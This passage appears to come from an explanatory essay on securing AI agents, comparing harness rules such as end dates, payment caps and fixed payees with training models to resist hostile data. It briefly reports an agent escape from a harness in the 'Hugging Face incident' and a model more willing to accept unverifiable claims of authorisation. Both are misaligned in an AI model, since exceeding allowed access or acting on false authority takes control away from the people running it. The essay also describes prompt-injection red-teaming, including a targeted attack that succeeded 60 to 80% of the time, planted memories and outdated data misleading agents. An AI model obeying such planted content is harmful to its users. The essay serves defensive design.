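Attackers keep trying until they find something that works on the particular system they are attacking. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios against Auto Mode, ten times each, and none succeeded. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked about 60 to 80% of the time. Rehberger's sample was small, but one reliable attack is enough to do damage. Public competitions can also bring in attackers who adapt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large one in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic,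 Meta and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies.

Better training can still reduce successful attacks to a level that many firms would accept, but resisting instructions is a different skill from recognising false or outdated facts. A model that never obeyed instructions on a web page would still have answered $40 at 17:00 on Monday. Karunanidhi's planted memories contained no instructions. GPT-5.5, when told to follow the evidence, gave up most of its correct medical answers after reading outdated advice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise argues that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent ignores every instruction in that data.

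Models may get better at handling facts too. Misleading collection dates confused older open models but barely affected the newest ones. A capable model could also choose when to recheck a price, perhaps with better timing than a fixed schedule, which could make some of the firm's expiry rules unnecessary. But the model would still have to fetch the page, because Monday's copy doesn't show that the price went up at 16:00.

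Permission is a separate problem from knowledge. Even a very capable model can't determine whether the manager will accept a 20% increase unless the manager has said so. Newer models aren't always more careful about this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

Some critics make the opposite objection, that a capable enough model will get around any harness. The Hugging Face incident shows that this can happen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes that escape to specific gaps, such as the package service's ability to make requests on the agents' behalf, and argues that people can inspect and repair explicit rules. If the firm removes a permitted use or brings an end date forward, a correctly working harness will also still block every action it blocked before, whereas retraining a model can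 improve one behaviour and worsen another.

As models get better at resisting injections, the firm can rely less on screening every sentence and let the assistant read more of the web when it only reports to a person. The end date, the payment cap and the fixed payee are still worth having because they take almost no work to enforce and protect against errors that resistance to injection doesn't prevent.

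### Where a simple rule is enough

Many systems don't need a record for each page. Suppose the firm's assistant only looked up prices, had no access to accounts or private data, and saved nothing between sessions. It could fetch the page for each question and give the price with its source and the time of the check. It would have no old content to expire and no order to limit. A wrong page could still mislead the manager, but the manager would know where to check the price.

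An assistant that answers from a small collection of the firm's own documents may also need only an owner and a review date for each document, as long as only named staff can edit the collection and the firm removes outdated versions from the index. A coding agent can rely mainly on isolation if it has no internet access or passwords and works on a copy of the project that the firm can discard.

The full record is worth keeping when a page's content can affect something after people stop looking at it, through a payment, a saved note or a command. Displayed text alone can also cause serious harm, so a service that only displays medicine doses still needs validity dates.

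For the accounting program, the firm could start with reports and no memory, then add a grant record when it first lets the assistant place an order. It could always have a person run the installation commands, because it installs the program only once and automating that step would save little time.
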